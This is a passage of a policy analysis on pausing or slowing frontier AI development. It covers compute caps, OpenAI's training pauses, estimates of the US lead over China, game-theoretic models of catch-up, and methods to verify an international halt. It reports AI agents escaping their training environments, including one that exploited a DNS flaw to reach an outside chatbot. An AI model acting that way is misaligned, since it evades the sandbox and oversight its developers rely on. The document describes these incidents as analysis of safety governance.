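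Lifland views the 14-day delay more favorably, calling it "non-negligible" and good practice for longer delays. An experiment could show whether a company can keep a new model from its own researchers, and what it learns from two weeks of testing, before a law depends on the answers.

But the measures also fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment work. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's commitments provide a few weeks and that the waiting period Amodei wants in law provides a few months. Gaining a year would require the agency to lengthen the wait considerably or the government to use its power to block models.

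### Compute caps or safety cases

Amodei would decide when to block a model by comparing its capability with the safeguards around it. A developer that could not make a convincing argument that its model was safe would have to stop. Carlsmith favours a similar rule for domestic regulation. He argues that a company whose mistake might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should have to approve it. A compute cap, by contrast, would slow careful and reckless companies equally and would not make their models safer.

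Westover replies that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. For the worst case in its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic called its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. An assessor given a claim like that would have to decide whether it was good enough while the company lost money every day. Westover expects most assessors to give in, and companies to continue as before with official approval.

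Westover would object to a rule that stops development only when models are about to become dangerous, even if assessors could judge every model perfectly. A company can discover a dangerous method and have it stolen without ever using a dangerous model. The rule also leaves no margin for error, and might leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Slowing down now shows rivals that a company is serious, while they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. The rule might also discourage companies from testing their models in ways that could reveal bad behaviour.

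These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but a compute cap also relies on judgement. Somebody must set the percentage, and auditors must decide which projects raise capability. But their decisions would be smaller, and they could correct a mistake at the next fortnightly report.

The two sides disagree less about the long run. Leicht would combine limits on compute, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Lifland and colleagues would start with simple limits on compute and switch to a risk ceiling once assessors were good enough. Westover would use a compute cap or a waiting period as a stopgap while researchers developed a science of risk assessment. They differ from Amodei mainly over what should restrain developers until that science exists.

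## Can one company or country hold back while rivals advance?

OpenAI has twice paused training of some of its strongest models while its competitors continued, first after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and again in September. Both pauses were short and partial, but they give some idea of what a leading company loses by holding back alone.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could restart. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations went on, partly to test the new safeguards, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, many jobs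 were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, and it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The pause doesn't seem to have driven customers away. People used GPT-6 Astra so heavily after its September release that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

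The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks exploited a flaw in its isolated environment's DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule under which staff were supposed to pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

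OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it added two independent barriers. ChatGPT and the company's developer service kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment work, so it probably wasted some compute. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

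Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not stop when OpenAI did, and said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. But in response to escapes by its own models, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reported in late September. By then, at a staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining on its own initiative.

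A leading company can therefore stop much of its frontier training for a week or two, keep its customers and start again, despite competition. A pause of several months would be much harder. OpenAI knew how to make the repairs it was waiting for, such as closing off a route to the internet, but a company waiting for someone to solve alignment could not tell its investors when training would resume.

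OpenAI also risked little of its competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that Anthropic's six-week delay was "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, while a six-month pause would last twice as long as that lead.

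OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If other companies' models keep escaping too, their developers may have to pause as often as OpenAI does to fix them, and each company would then fall less far behind its rivals by pausing.

### How far behind China is

If the US government made all its developers pause together, each developer would have to worry only about foreign rivals, which are further behind. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", Condon reports. Most estimates of that lead are between three and ten months.

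Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because anyone can download and test them and the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

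The measured lag of open-weight models depends partly on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so the lag grew by a day each day. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an older estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

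The choice of benchmarks makes a bigger difference. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or include them in its training data by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap in ability better. Their results are also closer to the Institute for Progress's estimate of eight months.

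Researchers disagree on whether the gap is closing. According to the same post, it was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, puts the gap at its widest a month earlier, at nearly ten months, and estimates that it has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months.

In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended the trend on that index and found that the gap would disappear around 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found a three-month gap on a related index.

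All these estimates compare public models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Amodei, who can see Anthropic's private models, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

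If the United States is six months ahead and stops, China may take more than six months to catch up. Followers make some of their progress by diffusion: learning from the leader's publications, imitating its models or stealing its secrets. Once the leader stops, they gradually run out of things to copy. Gan (2026) models this idea mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with one country as the leader and another as the follower.

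The model describes a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Research also becomes ten times faster over the period as better models help with it. The follower starts six months behind and never holds back. Its progress each month is:

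own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion. Gan sets its rate, δ, at 10.6%, so the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader. At the start, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader then stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated that 81% diffusion would make them consistent. Nobody has measured that percentage. Because the model assumes the 12-month catch-up time, it is not evidence that China would need a year to catch up. It is useful for explaining how catching up could take twice as long as the lead, and when it would not.

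A simplified example that leaves out growing compute and improving models shows the mechanism. Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances by one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower at first still advances by one unit a month. Once it has closed half the gap, it gets only 0.4 from diffusion and advances by 0.6. Near the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and advances by little more than 0.2. It closes the first half of the gap in 3.8 months and the second half in 8.2.

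In this simplified version, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, which gives 12 months. If diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress, catching up takes about twice as long as the lead, whatever the lead is. A three-month lead would allow a pause of about six months, and an eight-month lead a pause of about 16 months.

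A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner. The table shows Gan's results for the full model, all with a six-month lag.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's research speed (leader's = 1) | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

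In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than the leader took to cover the same ground, because the leader had less compute when it did that work over the previous six months. The follower starts with today's compute, which is twice what the leader had six months ago, so its initial pace is about 41% faster than the leader's was at the same stage (√2 ≈ 1.41).

China is probably somewhere in the middle of the table. In the first row, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, but the Institute for Progress estimates that China has about a tenth of America's AI compute. If Chinese researchers used it as efficiently as American ones, they would do research at √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times the American speed and catch up in eight or nine months.

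An American company that stops alone could expect to lose its lead within a few months, whereas a country that stops all its developers at once might have most of a year. If the company's closest rival has as much compute and is three months behind, Gan's formula gives the company about 2.6 months, and any copying would shorten that.

The calculation has a serious weakness because it assumes that diffusion happens at a steady rate. If spies stole the weights of the leader's best model, the follower would close most of the gap in a day, so Christiano wants companies to secure their secrets before they develop better algorithms. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security and tighter chip controls could both give the leader more time.

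Falling behind for a while need not mean losing the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for three years and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after restarting. This happens because the leader has accumulated a great deal of compute, while the follower has had nobody to copy since it moved ahead. But the result depends on the follower being weak at its own research and not using its temporary lead to attack or coerce the other country.

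### Whether an American slowdown also slows China

Lifland and colleagues argue that American restraint would also slow China. Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, would have weaker models to learn from, and spies would have worse algorithms and models to steal. Gan's equation includes this effect, and in the simplified example above, the follower eventually slows by almost 80% after the leader stops.

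The leader can also slow down without losing its lead, provided its research stays at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's main case, this requires only 0.86% of the leader's compute, because the follower's research is weak. If China's research were as strong as a tenth of American compute would allow, and China used half its compute for research, American developers would need to use about 5% of theirs. Lifland and colleagues' proposal leaves exactly 5% after setting aside 70% for customers and 25% for safety, so a rule that strict might leave the United States with no margin.

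Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee safety, however. In Gan's model, each country's monthly risk of catastrophe rises with its capability and falls as its safety research accumulates. Gan again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader racing at full speed. If we ignore the follower, capping monthly risk reduces this to 65%, and making researchers use older models reduces it to 68%. But when the follower races, both rules increase the total risk.

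| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The risk ceiling and the limit on newer models backfire because they slow the leader mainly near the end of the period, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous models, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Fixed shares of compute slow the leader throughout, including the early months when its models are less dangerous, and allow much more safety research.

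Lifland and colleagues can therefore be right that a slowdown makes China advance more slowly, and Gan can be right that it can increase the danger, because the follower makes less progress each month but has more months before the leader finishes. This is a reason to prefer compute limits over a risk ceiling while a foreign rival is racing, although Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run ceiling ideal.

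The result also depends on the assumption, behind the first column of risks, that the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example with some defensive measure. If it can't, finishing first is much less valuable, and neither the ceiling nor the limit on newer models is worse than racing. Gan's follower also keeps racing whatever the leader does, whereas a real government might take American restraint as a reason to slow down too.

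If both countries continue to the end, the leader can reduce the risk most by helping its rival become safer. Gan tests a version in which the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. If the leader races, this lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the leader limits capability research to 7.7% of its compute and uses 25% for safety, the risk falls from 90% to 35%. American developers could publish safety research without waiting for an agreement with China, though Chinese developers would still have to use it.

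## Could an international halt be verified?

If both countries stopped, neither would gain on the other, but each would need to know that the other had stopped. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, that he didn't know, partly because China might continue. Inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones that had been hidden, and check that known chips were not doing banned work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for doing this and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

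### Why inspectors would count chips

AI chips are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy in seconds, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Governments that controlled these sites could track every new chip to its data centre or stop production.

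Governments could keep a register of each chip's owner and location without any new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody moved chips between visits.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four weeks if they sustained 40% of their peak speed, though the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

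Chips could also help verify their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years to develop. The main difficulty is security. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

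### Finding a hidden cluster

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

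These figures are for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government disguised the site, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. This gap is serious because 100,000 H100s could repeat Astra's run in about nine months.

A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites exchange updates only occasionally, so they don't need a data centre's fast network. Plan S lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered, which alone would be too slow for a banned run. But sixty such groups together could reach the plan's limit of 10^24 operations in a month, ignoring the extra work of combining their results.

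*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes looking for these small sites by their electricity use. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average American households, so Parshall thinks they couldn't run on a home's supply. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most of them use much less at night. Of 796 larger buildings with detailed records, only six had a load nearly as steady as a training site's.

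A power company has found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company compared the electricity entering each part of its grid with the amount on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful cheat would pay for the electricity and put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of it. Inspectors would then have to visit a sample of the factories that could hide them. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that US federal officials make each year. A larger cluster could be hidden in fewer places. Performing 10^27 operations within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial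 sites use enough electricity to conceal that much power use.

Parshall's method does not cover sites that generate their own power, and it requires utilities to cooperate. Parshall studied only the American grid. For the method to reassure the US government, China would have to let foreigners examine its electricity records, or at least share the results with them.

### Checking what a known cluster is running

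Most proposals for a halt would let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. During training, chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated detecting this cycle with a meter outside a data centre. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

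Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the detector, by making the amount of work vary widely from one step to the next. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection. One has now been published, but it comes from simulated data centres. Because the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, other programs with a similar cycle would also set it off. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same researchers found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an owner could hide.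 The limit is much tighter if inspectors can also repeat the owner's declared work.

The owner would keep a log of every job. Inspectors would rerun parts of jobs they chose and check that the results matched. They would then add up the time the declared jobs had taken to see whether enough was left over for a banned training run. The reruns need a cluster that both countries trust not to leak secrets, since the jobs include the code and weights of the owner's best models. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order".

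They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' written questions, which involve little data, but could not exchange with other groups the huge updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables with existing equipment, without seeing any code. However, the slow connections might rule out image and video services, and better methods of distributed training would make the limit less effective.

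Other devices would monitor the chips more closely. One proposal is to seal a small secure processor in a box with each AI chip. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does, and would disable the chip if anyone tampered with the box. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster so it can be checked later, but so far offers only a schematic design.

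### People who might talk

A secret project also needs staff, and any of them might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on the use of thousands of chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In a complete system, each layer could detect cheating on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

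Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Under 1 year | Miss undeclared chips |
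| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation | A loyal team may keep the secret |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Someone may extract the secret keys |
| Secure processors sealed in with chips | 2 to 3 years, including production | Both countries must trust the design |
| Stronger security inside new chips | 3 to 5 years | Does not protect older chips |

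Scher and Thiergart estimated the times for the technical methods in November 2024, assuming strong political support. That support has not arrived, and very few people work on verification, so governments should probably not subtract the two years since then from these estimates.

Governments could begin a halt without the missing verification technology if they accepted more intrusion. Inspectors living at a data centre can make up for the lack of secure chips, and if they can't tell what a cluster is doing, they can have it switched off. A halt that started next year would have to rely heavily on both resident inspectors and shutdowns.

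### Why research is harder to check

Large training runs need thousands of chips, but much of the research behind them can be done with far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide.

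Scher, who also helped draft Plan S, lists 28 measures that could help:

- eight against secret projects, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants and sting operations
- twelve for organisations known to have the necessary skills, including resident auditors, AI systems that review all their code, and checks on research before publication
- five for monitored chips, including reviews of training code and of what people ask AI models to do
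- three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful against secret projects, and automated reviews against cheating by known organisations. Whistleblower schemes and interviews would be easy to set up, while most checks on chips still need a lot of research. Inspectors relying on automated code review would need to know that the owner had shown them all the code, and that the AI reviewer was competent and honest.

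Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which ones are worth using. If inspectors review the code of every large permitted run, a secret team can't test its discoveries in one without risking exposure. Making the research a crime would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

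As AI becomes able to do more research, a government could replace the scientists on a secret project, any of whom might talk, with copies of a model running on a hidden cluster. Interviews and whistleblowers would then reveal much less, so inspectors would depend more on finding the chips. Scher remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify limits on research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

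### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

The lower the limit governments set on training runs, the smaller the hidden clusters they have to worry about. Four of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set such a limit, from 10^24 operations in Plan S to 10^27. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the highest limit, but only three days to reach the lowest. The highest limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it would permit another training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, which took slightly less than 10^27 operations.

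Even a low compute limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. If a model reached a given score on a set of tests with less compute than any earlier model, the panel could lower the limit to match.

Changing the number is easy, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. The table shows how long it would be before a hidden cluster could match GPT-6 Astra with one year of training. In the faster column, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate used for Plan S. In the slower column, they become 50% more efficient each year, a rate Parshall uses for a strict halt. Both columns assume that the cheat knows the latest methods and that the chips have enough memory.

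| Hidden H100s | Operations in a year | Wait at the faster rate | Wait at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | None | None |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 years | 10.6 years |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 7.7 years | 20.8 years |

If satellites can reliably find only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, they would be enough to verify a halt for two to five years. After that, inspectors would need power records, informants or a better detection method. Limits on research could more than double this period, even if they only slowed progress to the lower rate. A halt of a year or two might not need these limits, but a ten-year halt would.

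### Why an agreement may have a time limit

Growing stocks of chips could undermine a halt even if algorithms did not improve. Gan extends the model of a leader and a follower to a case where both countries agree to stop for three years. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, just as when the leader stops alone. The follower's compute doubles every six months, so if it waits two years, it has 16 times as much and can do research four times as fast. It then needs only 5.74 months to close the same gap.

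The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up. To see when this window becomes too short, Gan gives each outcome a value. A pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If the other country finds out in time and restarts, the result is a race.

If the chance of catching a cheat in time is p, cheating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when p is about 32%. If the window is shorter, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance of catching a cheat, so monitoring costs more. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

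| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, so both countries would rather race.

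Gan finds several changes that would move that date. If the agreement also makes the follower do as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the three-year pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. A two-month delay between discovering cheating and restarting makes the date earlier, at month 10.9.

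The agreement also ends sooner if the follower is stronger. China's share of computing power suggests that it could do research at about a third of American speed, more than twice what Gan assumes in the main case. At that speed, cooperation would last between 2.5 and 8 months.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan also says there is no evidence for estimating how much each country values survival or control. At the required 32% chance of detection, most attempts to cheat would go undetected, and a government afraid of superintelligence would be unlikely to accept that.

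The leader's threat to restart may not be believable either. Under the much higher risks Gan uses in the rest of the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather let the other country cheat than race. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

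The general point that more chips leave less time to respond does not depend on these values. But Gan assumes that a cheating country can secretly use as much of its growing compute as it would in an open race. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a cheating country would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, and that number would not grow. A good chip register would therefore help inspectors catch cheating and also prevent growth in chip numbers from shortening the time to respond.

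Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. Extending Gan's equation to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about 1.1 months, and for an agreement to last that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the assumed amount. Plan A lets computing power grow and publishes all research, which would narrow the gap between the two countries and shorten the catch-up time further. But it also confines training to audited clusters and lets each country destroy the other's chips, a much harsher penalty than a return to racing. Whether the plan could last five years would depend mainly on how many chips its inspectors had missed.

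### Whether a halt needs a surveillance state

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The pause would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling inference. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

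Chip registers would intrude little on personal privacy, because they would track expensive industrial equipment that few private individuals own. Even Plan S would exempt the smallest clusters. Inspectors in data centres would mostly threaten companies' trade secrets. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978 without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Satellite images would show little more than roofs and cooling equipment.

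Power monitoring is broader because it involves the records of every large electricity customer. If Parshall is right that a home could not support even 16 chips, inspectors could leave homes alone and focus on businesses, which American law protects less strongly against searches. But governments can use electricity records for other purposes. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw.

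Checks on what chips are doing differ greatly in how much they reveal about users. A power meter outside the building or a limit on cables reveals almost nothing, but Scher's list also includes programs that scan people's questions to AI models, and the models' answers, for banned research. To be reliable, these programs would have to cover nearly every chip that could run a capable model. The programs could pass only suspicious cases to human reviewers, and many AI companies already scan for misuse. Even so, a worldwide system of this kind would come close to what Hodak describes.

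Limits on research would be hardest on researchers, who could face interviews, monitoring software on their computers and perhaps lie detectors, and might need approval before publishing. This would affect tens of thousands of people rather than whole populations, but Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting checks to large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, restricting checks to large clusters would rule out searches for the small ones on which much research takes place.

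Hendrycks's pause covers only the biggest runs, so at first governments could enforce it mainly by watching chip factories and large data centres. But he wants the pause to be indefinite, and a fixed limit on the size of runs would allow more capable models every year. To prevent this, governments would have to check smaller clusters and research too. At the rates in the table above, a model trained on 16 chips could match GPT-6 Astra within 8 to 21 years, and by then enforcement would need much of the surveillance that Hodak fears.

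## Would governments order or agree to a halt?

Inspectors could verify a halt only if governments wanted one, and the US president does not. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to a TechRadar feature also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. He wants AI companies to police themselves. Some members of Congress want officials to be able to block a dangerous model, and a few want to stop frontier development altogether.

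### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

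1. monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, with measures to keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

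The accord doesn't require companies to stop a training run, and it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Rival companies could use those meetings to discuss a joint pause, but the accord doesn't commit them to do so.

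### Three bills that could block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a day after the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft, according to Targeted News Service.

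| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over a model | Government can block a dangerous one | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue an emergency halt order |
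| Direct power over the pace of development | None | None | Limits on the growth of capability or on the inputs to development |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to judge a model against. The MONITOR Act would work like drug licensing. It could keep a model off the market indefinitely, but the developer could continue training the next one.

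Only the SAFE AI Act could slow development itself. It would let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI R&D. A low enough limit on capability growth would amount to a pause. Companies would probably challenge such a limit in court, and CAISI would need a much bigger budget to enforce it.

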